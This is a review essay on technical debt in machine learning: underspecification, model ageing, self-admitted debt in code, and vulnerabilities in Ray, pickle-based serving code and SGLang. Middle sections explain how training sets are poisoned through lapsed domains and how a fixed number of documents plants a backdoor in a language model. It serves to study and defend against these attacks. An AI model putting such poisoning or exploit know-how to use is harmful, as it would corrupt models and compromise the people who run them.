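Even a pipeline with no mistakes can produce models that differ in ways a normal test doesn't reveal. Suppose two sensors agree in every training record. A model can rely on the first, the second or the average of both, and chance may decide which. All three versions will get the same test score, but if the second sensor later breaks, the version that relies on it will fail, while the one that relies on the first will still work.

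In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a pipeline underspecified when its training data and test do not determine which of many equally good models it will return. The team, which included Sculley of the 2015 paper on hidden debt, trained the same model repeatedly and changed only the random seed, the number that sets the model's random starting point. They then compared the copies on unusual inputs.

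Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On photographs with altered brightness, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the altered ones, so choosing the copy with the best test score would not have helped.

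The team found the same problem in medical models. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a camera type that was not in the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for images from the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new camera. The new camera's test had only 287 images, but chance would not easily explain why the ten copies differed more on it.

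Another experiment used records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Fifteen versions of the model had similar scores on the standard test. The researchers then moved each patient's records to a different time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Staff usually measure creatinine in the morning, so an extra test at night suggests that they are worried about the patient. The models had learned from the hospital's routine as well as from the patients' health, so their predictions changed even though the patients' kidneys had not.

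Two versions that differed only in their seed reacted very differently to the changes. The changes pushed many risk scores across the decision threshold, mostly for different patients or at different times in the two versions. D'Amour and colleagues note that such shifts can delay or prevent a warning. A hospital could cause something similar by changing its laboratory schedule, although the experiment altered stored records rather than observing a real change.

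Underspecification can arise without anyone taking a shortcut, but it becomes debt when a team retrains a model, checks that the new score matches the old one and puts off testing the model under the conditions it will face in use. An ordinary accuracy check can't show how the models differ, because they were chosen to match on that check. In a preliminary test, the researchers removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs and got the same standard score. The model had a data dependency it didn't need, like the old product numbers in the example from Sculley and colleagues.

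In the same experiments, the team trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, with different seeds. On a benchmark for social stereotypes, the copies' overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard. If a company uses a language model through a provider's interface and the provider switches to a new version that does equally well on general benchmarks, the company's program may start to behave differently even though its own code has not changed. The company can detect this only by regularly running its own set of test questions. This is an inference from the BERT results, since the researchers trained those models themselves and did not measure any provider's changes.

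### Ageing without retraining

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, changed nothing in the model and let time pass. They used 32 sets of dated records on the weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 shares. For each simulated release, they picked a random date, trained a model on the preceding year and tested it on data from some later date. They then calculated

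E = (mean squared error at the later date) / (mean squared error at release).

A value of 1 means the model is as accurate as it was when it was released. At 2, the squared error has doubled, so a typical error is about 41% larger.

The team tried four standard kinds of model on each data set, from linear regression to a neural network. Of the 128 combinations, 91% got worse with age. All of them had started well, explaining between 70% and 90% of the variation in the outcome. Some declined gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one data set, a neural network began to deteriorate after a good first year, but a linear regression remained accurate throughout. In a third group, the median error stayed moderate but the spread of errors widened, so users would get more very bad predictions.

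The 91% is a share of combinations and doesn't indicate how much worse a typical model became. The combinations are also not independent, because eleven American stocks can fall on the same day and a storm can delay flights at several airports. The researchers chose the data sets, so the 91% is not an estimate for models in general.

Vela and colleagues argue that ageing is different from drift and that drift cannot fully explain it, because some models coped well with changing data while others failed on data that looked steady. They had excluded any data set with an abrupt change in the outcome, but the relation between inputs and outcome can change even if the outcome looks steady. For example, if the average flight delay stays at 12 minutes but the main cause shifts from bad weather to crew shortages, that is also drift, and a model that relies on the weather forecast will get worse.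 The experiment does show that the choice of model matters a great deal, and that a team can't assume a model is working well just because the outcome looks normal.

All these models would have passed a test at release, and an alarm for sudden changes in the outcome would not have gone off. To detect the problem, the team would have had to compare recent predictions with what happened and look at the spread of the errors as well as the average. The comparison takes a day for flight delays but much longer for a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a ten-year loan.

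Retraining a stale model carries its own risks, as the simulated hospital alerts showed. Vela and colleagues note that healthcare and other high-risk industries have preferred to avoid automatic retraining, so an old model may be the result of a cautious decision. Follow-up studies can show whether models in hospitals decay in the same way.

### Training data at lapsed web addresses

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten large sets of images that researchers use to train models. The publishers of these data sets supply a list of web addresses, each with a caption or a name, instead of the images themselves, because storing billions of images is expensive and copying them raises privacy and copyright problems. Anyone training a model on one of these sets downloads the images from the listed addresses.

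The owner of a website has to keep paying for its domain name. If the payments stop, someone else can buy the name and decide what the old addresses return, so the pictures may change even though the list of addresses stays the same.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in the ten lists in 2022 and checked which lapsed ones were for sale. At 2023 prices, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each data set for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is roughly 41,000 images. For $1,000, the share was at least 0.02% to 0.79%, depending on the data set, according to the paper's text. The paper's table gives 0.01% to 0.61%.

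Older lists were more exposed. About 6.5% of the images in a 2010 collection of faces were on expired domains, compared with 0.3% in a large collection from 2022. Even a new list can be exposed. The publishers of COYO-700M took almost a year to collect its addresses, so on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that someone could have bought for less than $1,000.

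The researchers then bought six domains from each list and recorded who asked for the images. They returned an error message instead of an image, so they poisoned nothing. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have affected, using strict rules to exclude search engines and other unrelated visitors.

To test what an attack could do, researchers trained a model on their own computers after replacing 1,000 of the LAION-400M images, or 0.00025% of the total. They could change the images but not the captions. The model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as indecent succeeded more than 90% of the time. A test of average accuracy would be unlikely to reveal that a model misclassifies one particular image among millions.

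### Why the missing check is debt

A cryptographic hash would expose the substitution. The publisher lists a hash of each image when collecting it, and the downloading program rejects any file with a different hash. Leaving out the hashes saves work at release and causes no trouble as long as the original owners keep their domains. When a domain lapses, an attacker who takes it over can substitute images undetected. The omission is latent debt, and it fits the definition better than many software faults do because the shortcut, the saving and the later harm are all easy to identify.

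Technical debt from missing hashes can also be impossible to fully fix. Carlini and colleagues could not get the original files of LAION-400M because nobody had saved them. A publisher who calculates the hashes years later can only certify what the web addresses return by then, including any picture an attacker has already put there.

Publishers have a reason to leave out hashes, though, because a hash changes even if a website only resizes or compresses a picture. By August 2022, nine months after the original release, about 183 million images in LAION-400M were noticeably different from the first version, and almost all the changes were probably innocent. Strict checking would have discarded at least 45% of the data to guard against a possible attacker. Omitting the hashes may have been prudent when the list was only a research tool, but a poor choice once companies trained products on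 it.

Publishing the hashes is not enough either, because the downloading program has to check them. Two of the older data sets had hashes, but nearly all the programs that people used to download the images ignored them, and the publisher could not fix this alone. Smaller data sets can have the same weakness, since other researchers have built some almost entirely from the addresses in a larger one.

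After the warning from Carlini and colleagues, six of the ten data sets adopted the recommended checks. But three large data sets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes for their images.

The same paper describes a similar weakness in copies of Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but many language models are trained on copies that Wikipedia makes on a published schedule. A false edit made just before the copying stays in the copy even after volunteers correct the live page. Because the weakness comes from predictable timing, the paper proposes copying the pages in random order or waiting before accepting recent edits.

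Carlini and colleagues showed that the vulnerability exists and how much it would cost to exploit, but they found no evidence that anyone had used lapsed domains for this purpose. In one data set, they found only one domain that had changed hands and now returned different pictures, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They also found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, although they inspected only a few thousand of the millions of domains with changed images.

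### A fixed number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of a language model's training data, as many researchers had assumed. If so, larger data sets would offer some protection, since 0.01% of a trillion words is 100 million words to plant. The team trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The larger models were trained on more data, with the amount ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

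The attack was meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. It took nearly the same number of poisoned documents for every size of model. The largest data set was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of its text that had to be poisoned was about a fortieth of the share for the smallest. The team found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a task.

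Suppose a developer accepts a poorly controlled data source because it provides only one in every 100,000 training documents. That is 100 documents in a collection of 10 million, and 10,000 in a collection of a billion. If the number of documents an attacker needs stays the same, the source becomes more dangerous as the collection grows, even though its share has not changed. Old debt in a data pipeline can therefore become more serious when the company trains a larger model on more data.

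An ordinary accuracy test offers little protection against a backdoor, because the test questions are unlikely to contain the trigger. In their 2025 experiments, Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, so they measured how many documents are enough to create a backdoor, but not how hard it is to get them past a developer's filters. Combining that number with the prices Carlini and colleagues found for lapsed domains would be unreliable, because those prices were for pictures and the two teams attacked different kinds of model. The largest model Souly and colleagues tested was also much smaller than the leading commercial models, so the result may not hold at that scale.

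### The experimenter chose the defect

The size of an effect in an experiment doesn't show how common the defect is. A developer who holds a phone sideways will probably notice within a minute that the app has stopped recognising things, and then no customer experiences the 39% loss. The average damage depends on how often a defect occurs, how long it goes unnoticed and how much harm it does in the meantime. Suppose one mistake halves accuracy in one app out of 1,000, and another lowers it by 2% in one app out of five. Averaged over all apps, the second mistake does eight times as much damage, though its effect would look much smaller in an experiment.

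This objection is most serious for the study of dirty data. In some tests, Budach and colleagues corrupted up to 100% of the records, a far higher share than in most working pipelines. They used artificial errors partly because an earlier study had found that most benchmark data sets contain few real errors and that these had an insignificant effect on the models. Their experiment can't show whether real errors are usually mild or benchmark data are cleaner than the data in a hospital or a bank.

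This objection is weaker against the other studies. Qiu and colleagues took their mistakes from engineers who had seen them in real products, though the engineers gave no counts. Carlini and colleagues didn't create the lapsed domains, and they found some for sale in every data set they examined, so they measured how widespread the weakness was. The only defect Vela and colleagues introduced was the passage of time, which affects every model that stays in use.

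The choice of defect can also make the problem look smaller than it is. D'Amour and colleagues think they underestimated the differences between models because they mostly varied the random seed rather than the many other arbitrary choices developers make. Budach and colleagues tested one kind of error at a time, as did Qiu and colleagues, but a neglected pipeline may contain several. The kidney experiment did combine two changes, and the models' performance fell most when the researchers both shifted the time of day and removed the extra blood tests.

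## Studies of source code: how much debt machine learning projects carry

Public source code gives some idea of how common technical debt is, because developers often admit to shortcuts in comments, and the project's history shows when each comment was added.

### How researchers find admitted debt

Studies of self-admitted technical debt usually start with projects on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code along with its history. A program extracts the comments, and a classifier trained on labelled examples identifies those that admit debt. *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software* (Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) quotes the comment "this is naive and probably not robust", which a search for "TODO" would miss. Researchers then read a sample of the flagged comments and sort them by type.

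To find out how long the debt lasts, they go through the saved changes and note when each comment appears and disappears. Many comments are still there when the study ends, so nobody knows their full lifetime. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard statistical method, allows for this. It gives the share of comments that survive beyond time t as

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ),

where the product runs over every removal time up to t, dᵢ is the number of comments removed at that time, and nᵢ is the number still under observation just before it.

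Suppose researchers track ten comments. One disappears after 100 days, so the estimated share that survives is 9/10. Four others belong to young projects, and their records end soon afterwards. When one of the remaining five disappears, the estimate falls to 9/10 × 4/5, or 72%. Counting two removals among ten comments would give 80%, because that treats the four comments with short records as if they had survived.

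### Twice as many admissions

Bhatia and colleagues compared 318 machine learning projects with 318 others, all written in Python, using data up to summer 2021. They left out copies of other projects and anything with fewer than five Python files or a month or less of history. Five groups of machine learning projects dealt with images, speech, text, games and self-driving cars, and a sixth consisted mostly of teaching material.

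The classifier flagged 1.87% of 424,248 comments in the machine learning projects and 0.93% of about 1.5 million comments in the others. Among the machine learning projects, the rate was highest for self-driving cars, at 3.2%, and lowest for audio and the teaching group, at 1.6%.

Machine learning developers also rewrote their code much more, although the files were less complex. This fits the trial and error of finding a good model. But Bhatia and colleagues compared such factors one at a time, so they could not separate the effect of machine learning from that of frequent rewriting.

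The team examined 611 of the flagged comments from machine learning projects and discarded about 40% as flagged by mistake or too vague to classify. Of the remaining 367, 36% were about missing features or improvements, 30% about untidy or makeshift code, 12% about configuration, 8% about known defects and 5% about missing tests. Researchers disagree about whether missing features and known defects are technical debt, and excluding them would reduce the total by about 44%. Comments about configuration, defects and tests seem the most likely to matter for safety, and they make up about a quarter of the total.

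The team also sorted 370 comments by pipeline stage. Model building had 30%, data preparation 25%, data reading 9%, deployment 8% and validation 4%. The rest were in other code or impossible to place. The paper also gives 46.7% for model building, which does not match its own counts. The figure for validation may be low because projects with hardly any validation code have few places to leave such comments.

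### How long the comments last

Bhatia and colleagues report that a machine learning file had a 36% chance of still being free of admitted technical debt a year after its creation, compared with at least 90% for a file in a project without machine learning. Developers removed the debt faster in machine learning projects, after a median of 1.1 years versus 4.1 years in the others.

That second result is doubtful. The same paper estimates that 89% of admissions in machine learning projects survive for two years, so the median lifetime of all admissions cannot be 1.1 years. The 1.1-year figure probably covers only comments that were later removed. It is also close to the median age of the machine learning projects, 1.15 years, and a comment cannot be older than its project. The other projects had a median age of 4.16 years, and Bhatia and colleagues accept that the machine learning projects'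 youth may explain the difference.

Developers can remove a comment without repairing the code. In 52% of the removals from machine learning projects, they deleted the whole file. In other cases, they may have deleted only the comment and left the problem.

Developers typically introduced the longest-lasting debt in simpler files, as part of large changes that touched many directories. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that developers pay more attention to complicated files and consider debt in simple ones harmless. The unit conversion script in the imagined hospital would be easy to overlook for the same reason.

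### Software built on language models

*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) repeated the comparison with data up to November 2025. It covered 159 of the machine learning projects that Bhatia and colleagues had studied, 159 ordinary projects, and 159 projects built around large language models since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| | Language-model software | Machine learning | Other software |
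|---|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged as admitting debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median time to a project's first admission | 492 days | 204 days | 1,005 days |
| Median survival of an admission | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Admissions removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| First admission in a file removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

Language-model projects had about as much admitted debt as older machine learning projects. Machine learning projects had 1.27 times the rate of other software, down from twice the rate in the earlier study. Selvanayagam and colleagues think this is probably because the field has matured. However, the rate for other software more than tripled between the studies, from 0.93% to 3.23%, although both used the same classifier. Ordinary software is unlikely to have become that much worse in four years, so the change probably has more to do with which projects and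 comments each team counted.

The figures for individual files are even harder to reconcile. Bhatia and colleagues found that debt typically appeared in a machine learning file after 10 days, while the new study found 441 days for a sample of the same projects. Selvanayagam and colleagues attribute the difference to developers having since deleted or stabilised many experimental files. But if a file had debt on its tenth day in 2021, later changes don't alter that, so the two medians must cover largely different files or rest on different calculations. For language-model software, the new study gives a median of 1,144 days, longer than the roughly three years those projects are supposed to have existed.

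The last row of the table may be the most important for latent debt. Developers removed about half of all admissions but rarely removed the first one in a file. The paper's explanation is that they tidy up recent work and leave early decisions alone because other code has come to depend on them.

In the language-model projects, 30% of the admitted debt was in deployment and monitoring and 23% was in pretraining, the main round of training on a large body of text. Many of the quoted comments are about speed or memory, such as one about a fixed batch size that a developer meant to revisit. Other debt is in the wording of the instructions a program sends to the model. *PromptDebt* (2025) quotes a developer's note to "figure out how to create system prompt", meaning the model's standing instructions.

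### When developers take on the debt

Recupito, De Martino and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at the Lifecycle of DL-Specific Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, studied 40 projects that use deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. They found the change that introduced each of 185 comments in which developers admitted technical debt. Developers wrote 81 of the comments in the first quarter of a project's changes, 98 in the middle half and only 6 in the last quarter. The first quarter therefore had about 1.7 times as many comments per change as the middle half.

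Recupito and colleagues could classify the purpose of 181 of these changes. Developers were adding a feature in 64 cases, fixing a bug in 55 and improving existing functions in 41. Bug fixes can therefore create new debt. In a widely used library for generating images, a developer who was fixing a bug noted that the code lacked a step to rescale its input. A similar mistake lowered accuracy in the phone experiment, but Recupito and colleagues did not test whether the missing step affected the library's output.

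The paper's data cover 185 cases of debt, all still in the code, so they cannot show how quickly developers resolved debt. The paper says developers resolved some kinds more quickly than others, for example debt in the use of software frameworks, but the shorter times only mean that the comments recording that debt were more recent.

### Algorithm debt

Some deep learning debt is algorithm debt, which *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2026) defines as debt from inefficient implementations of algorithms. These implementations limit how far a system can grow and make the model worse. The definition excludes badly chosen models and poor data. It also excludes calculations that nobody knew were slow, because developers take on algorithm debt knowingly.

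The technical debt that developers record in code comments varies in severity. One comment is a warning that creating an intermediate array "might be very slow", and another is a note that the program can handle only one example at a time. A third reads "Add an epsilon", a tiny number that programmers often put in a formula to prevent division by zero. The first two problems mostly waste time and money, but an unstable formula can cause a silent failure.

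The survey cites an earlier count of admitted debt in seven deep learning frameworks, the shared software developers use to build models. Algorithm debt made up between 5.6% and 20.7% of that debt. A fault in a framework could reach many products, though the count does not show that any fault did. The concept of algorithm debt is still unsettled. Only 7 of the 42 studies in the survey mention it by name, and Simon and colleagues inferred it from related problems in the other 35.

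### Outdated and unused dependencies

Nearly all machine learning software relies on libraries that other people maintain. Selvanayagam and colleagues could classify 143 comments from the language-model projects. Of these, 11.2% were about waiting for a change in such a library, as in "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated", and another 6.3% described workarounds for missing or faulty features in outside models and tools. The comments include only the conflicts with dependencies that developers noticed, so they don't measure how many were missed.

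Researchers can measure outdated dependencies without relying on code comments by comparing the version a project uses with the latest release. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) calls the difference technical lag and treats it as separate from technical debt, which it limits to the quality of a system's own code, but an update that a team has put off is still a postponed repair. The overview cites a study of 4,600 GitHub projects, not specifically machine learning ones, in which 81.5% had outdated dependencies. According to *On The Relation Between Outdated Docker Containers, Severity Vulnerabilities and Bugs* (2018), 69% of the developers interviewed for the GitHub study did not know their dependencies were outdated, so their code comments would not record this debt.

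The 2018 paper also cites a finding that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues as systems with up-to-date ones. Of these figures, this one comes closest to linking debt with vulnerability. But if "security issues" means known weaknesses in the libraries, part of the link is true by definition, because new releases are often made to fix such weaknesses.

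Unused dependencies can add weaknesses without adding any benefit. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) examined 15 machine learning containers from TensorFlow, PyTorch and the chipmaker Nvidia. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run. Unnecessary code and dependencies accounted for up to 80% of a container's size and worsened its vulnerabilities by up to 99%. Both figures are maximums, so those for a typical container may be much lower. A weakness in code that never runs may also be useless to an attacker who has no other way in.

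None of these figures measures the share of machine learning projects with a known vulnerability. The 81.5% figure and the fourfold risk apply to software in general, and 15 containers are too few to represent the field. Records of actual attacks through dependencies are separate evidence.

### What the comments leave out

Comments record only debt that a developer noticed and chose to write down. The hospital's "TODO" would appear in such a study, but the staffing program's undeclared dependence on the score would not, nor would a lapsed web address in a list of training images. Bhatia and colleagues excluded debt in data, trained models and design documents, although much of the debt that Sculley and colleagues describe is in the connections between such parts. The rate also depends on how candid developers are, so a careful team that writes down every shortcut will look worse than a careless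 team that writes down none.

Hospitals and banks may have more or less debt than open-source projects. They have stricter rules and more formal reviews, but also older systems that outsiders cannot inspect. Selvanayagam and colleagues warn that their sample may miss patterns in medical and financial software.

The classifier's mistakes are a more immediate problem. In the 2026 study, 44% of the 377 flagged comments that the team checked did not admit debt. If that share holds for all flagged comments, the true rate for language-model software is about 2.2% rather than 3.95%. Manual checking may also miss errors. Bhatia and colleagues published the comment "Train on a negative log likelihood of classifying the right move" as an example of admitted debt, but it looks like an ordinary description of the code.

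Bhatia and colleagues argue that the classifier should make mistakes equally often in both groups of projects, so their two-to-one ratio holds. But they checked only comments from the machine learning projects. If the classifier was wrong about 40% of those and 20% of the others, the ratio would fall to 1.5. The smaller gap in the 2026 study would disappear if the error rates were 44% and 29%. Better classifiers may reduce these errors. Melin and Eisty (2024), in *Exploring the Advances in Using Machine Learning to Identify Technical Debt*, found that classifiers based on the language model BERT did significantly better than others, though researchers have not settled on one method.

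### From debt to failure

None of the three studies that traced admitted debt through project histories links the amount of debt to later failures or vulnerabilities. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not conclusively measure the damage debt does. Recupito and colleagues leave the effect on quality to future work. Selvanayagam and colleagues describe debt in deployment code as an immediate operational risk, but they counted comments rather than incidents. They do cite research connecting admitted debt with maintenance effort and frequent changes, which supports the original idea that debt creates extra work later. *How Do Community Smells Influence Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Projects?* (2025) examines poor organisation among developers as a possible cause of debt in 155 projects.

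A direct test would measure debt in many projects on the same date, then count the failures and vulnerabilities that users report over the next few years. It would have to allow for project size and how often the code changes. Earlier research has found more bugs in code that developers rewrite often, and Bhatia and colleagues found more rewriting in files with admitted debt. A simple comparison could therefore make debt look dangerous even if the rewriting caused both the comments admitting debt and the bugs.

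## Vulnerability records and attacks on neglected components

Public vulnerability records are more direct evidence than code comments, because they describe particular weaknesses, give dates and sometimes show that attackers used them. The main catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), is run by the American non-profit MITRE and gives each reported flaw a number. CISA adds its own assessment to many of these records, and its separate *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* lists flaws that attackers have used.

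Each CVE record covers one software flaw, however many victims it has. Suppose 10,000 companies run a program with such a flaw, 500 of them have left the program open to the internet, and attackers have broken into 20. A news report that gives the number of exposed companies as the number attacked makes the number of victims look 25 times as large. Such errors are common in reports about machine learning software.

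### Ray: a control panel without a login

Ray is open-source software that spreads a large computation, such as training a model, across a group of machines called a cluster. Users submit jobs through a control panel, and a job can contain any command. For years Ray had no login of its own, so anyone who could reach the panel over a network could run commands on the cluster, which is known as remote code execution. The security company Bishop Fox warned that an intruder could take over every machine in the cluster and might also obtain the credentials for the cluster's cloud account.

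MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) dates from 28 November 2023. CISA rated the vulnerability's severity 9.8 out of 10, but the record is tagged "disputed". Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, considers the report irrelevant because Ray's documentation tells users to run it only inside a strictly controlled network.

Two days after the record appeared, Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) announced fixes for four of the five reported problems and called them bugs rather than vulnerabilities. According to Plushcap's summary of the notice, Anyscale described the fifth problem, the missing login, as a design decision, but accepted that a login could be a useful extra layer of defence and planned to add one in a future release.

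The login arrived about two years later, in version 2.52.0. VulnCheck, another security company, reports in *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* that the login stays off unless the user turns it on, though Anyscale plans to change that. VulnCheck gave this default setting a separate CVE number. The CVE programme later withdrew the number because the setting was not a valid vulnerability under Anyscale's security model, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025). The number also conflicted with the 2023 record.

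Updating Ray was therefore never enough to solve the problem. A company could have had the latest version of every package and still have left the panel open. But it could have closed the panel to outsiders at any time by changing its network settings.

Most of what is known about the attacks comes from Oligo Security, a company that sells protection against them. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes two campaigns by different attackers. Oligo announced the first in March 2024 and traced it back to late 2023. Oligo found the second in November 2025 and thinks it may have begun in September 2024. In both campaigns, the intruders used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency and looked for data and passwords.

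In the second campaign, the attackers used Ray's scheduling system to send their program to every machine in a cluster. They typically took only about 60% of the processing power so that the owners would not notice. Ray's control panel showed the graphics chips as idle while the chips were mining, so an owner who relied on it would have seen nothing wrong.

The evidence that these attacks took place is fairly strong. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw the intruders' jobs in the histories of compromised clusters, watched a remote connection that stayed open for 22 hours, and followed changes to the attackers' code on the code-hosting website GitLab until GitLab removed it. Independent confirmation is harder to find. MITRE lists the first campaign in its database of attacks, but cites Oligo for the details. CISA's assessment of March 2024 records only a public demonstration of the flaw. OpenCVE's copy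 of the database entry, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), shows that the flaw is not on CISA's list of exploited flaws, possibly because there was no repaired version for CISA to tell people to install.

The number of victims is unknown. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that thousands of exposed servers "had already been compromised" in the first campaign, but elsewhere in the same article they give "thousands" as the number exposed. They put the number of exposed servers in November 2025 at more than 230,000 in one place and over 200,000 in another. Some of these were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo had confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or compromised. Hive Pro's *ShadowRay Strikes Back* describes a campaign "to compromise over 200,000 exposed Ray servers globally", which is easy to misread as the number of victims.

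It is also uncertain how much the number of exposed servers grew. A caption in the Oligo article gives a tenfold increase, but growth from a few thousand servers to 230,000 would be far more than that.

Stolen computing power is a financial loss. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an A100, a powerful Nvidia chip, at $3 to $4 an hour. At that price, intruders who used eight of these chips for 30 days would take about $17,000 to $23,000 worth of computing time. The loss would be smaller if the chips would otherwise have been idle. Nobody has published a total for either campaign.

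The missing login can reasonably be called technical debt, because Anyscale had written in 2023 that it would add one later. Anyscale could reply that users took the shortcut by connecting Ray to the internet against its instructions, and both may be true. It is clear how the open panel gave access to the rest of the cluster and that the owners were harmed, but Oligo's account does not mention anyone changing a model or its predictions.

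### ShadowMQ: a flaw that spread by copying

A large language model often runs on several machines, and a serving program coordinates them and answers users' requests. Many serving programs send messages between machines with ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and some decode the messages with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. Pickle is convenient because it can store almost anything in a line or two of code. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object as well as the data, as explained by CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Python carries out these instructions when it loads the file, so anyone who can send a message to a serving program that decodes it with pickle can make the program run their code.

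Lumelsky (2025) reports in *ShadowMQ* that Oligo found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then in several other serving programs. Developers had copied code from one project to another, sometimes line by line. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM" (vLLM is another serving program). The developers of Modular's Max Serve had borrowed from both.

This kind of copying saves the work of designing a messaging system, and the flaw has no visible effect as long as only trusted machines send messages. But fixing the original doesn't fix the copies, and the original's developers may not know that the copies exist, much as a model's owners may not know about its undeclared consumers.

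Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data, and published the flaw in October 2024 (GCVE, 2024). GCVE (2025) lists every version of Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM before 0.18.2 as affected and gives a publication date of 1 May 2025. Modular repaired Max Serve in June 2025, according to Lumelsky, five months before MITRE's *CVE-2025-60455* (2025) appeared. The Max Serve flaw affected only users who had turned on an experimental feature.

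Lumelsky also counts vLLM as fixed, because a new engine without the flaw had become the default. But in MITRE's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025), the developers explain that they decided not to repair the old engine because the change would be "fairly invasive", and they advise anyone still using it to keep it on a secure network. A later OSV entry, *PYSEC-2026-2017*, lists 0.10.0 as the first unaffected version. For over a year before that record, vLLM had been one of the programs others copied from, so its code mattered beyond its own users.

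The developers knew about the flaw and left it in the old engine because the repair would take too much work, which is a clear example of technical debt. Their decision may still have been sensible. The flaw mattered only when one model was split across several machines in a particular way, a setup the developers thought was uncommon. An attacker also had to control the main machine first or redirect traffic inside the network.

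Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working model servers. But ZeroMQ is a general-purpose library, so an open connection may not involve machine learning or pickle. Oligo demonstrated attacks on its own copies of two programs, but it reported no attacks by anyone else.

CISA likewise recorded no exploitation of the flaws in Llama Stack, vLLM, TensorRT-LLM (OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23254*, 2025) or Max Serve (OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-60455*, 2025). But these assessments came very early. CISA assessed the vLLM flaw 29 minutes after the record appeared, so "none" is weak evidence about exploitation in the following months.

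### When the same flaw keeps coming back

Oligo warned in November 2025 that SGLang's fixes were incomplete. CERT/CC published four notes on SGLang in 2026. Eight of the 13 flaws in those notes involved pickle or a similar way of loading Python objects.

| Date of note | Flaws | Involving unsafe loading | Patch listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | 3 | 3 | Version 0.5.10 |
| 18 May | 3 | 2 | None |
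| 16 July | 1 | 1 | None |
| 30 July | 6 | 2 | None |

CERT/CC told the developers about the May flaws on 2 April and had received no reply when it published them 46 days later, according to its *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026). CERT/CC describes the first July flaw as "structurally similar" to two of the earlier ones in *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026). It also credits the developers with starting to replace pickle throughout the program, although the unsafe setting was still the default.

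One of the flaws of 30 July was in a safeguard, a loader that SGLang's developers had written to block a list of dangerous operations. CERT/CC reports that the list was incomplete and an attacker could bypass it. Such a list is quicker to write than a replacement for pickle, but it works only if it includes every dangerous operation.

None of the SGLang flaws affects every installation, because most require a particular optional feature and an attacker has to be able to reach the program over the network. CERT/CC says that SGLang accepts connections from all networks by default, but Antiproof, in a write-up of the May flaws, says that the code accepts connections only from the same machine unless the user changes a setting. However, every serving example in the official installation guide changes that setting, so users who copy the examples take on configuration debt that exposes the program.

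The SGLang case meets two of the four conditions well. A dated warning preceded the 2026 flaws, and an incoming message can lead directly to control of the machine. But the four notes contain no count of exposed servers or report of an attack, so the case shows that postponed repairs left a program vulnerable but doesn't show that they hurt anyone.

### Model files that run code

Pickle is also a common format for saving trained models, so opening a model file may run code hidden inside it. An attacker can publish a useful-looking model on a sharing site and wait for someone to download and open it, without needing to reach the victim's server.

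Software can reduce the danger by accepting only a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has a setting for this. In one of the July flaws, according to CERT/CC, SGLang falls back to PyTorch's unrestricted mode when it loads certain model files from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The fallback keeps old files working, a typical reason for technical debt, but it also lets an attacker avoid the protection by supplying an old-style file.

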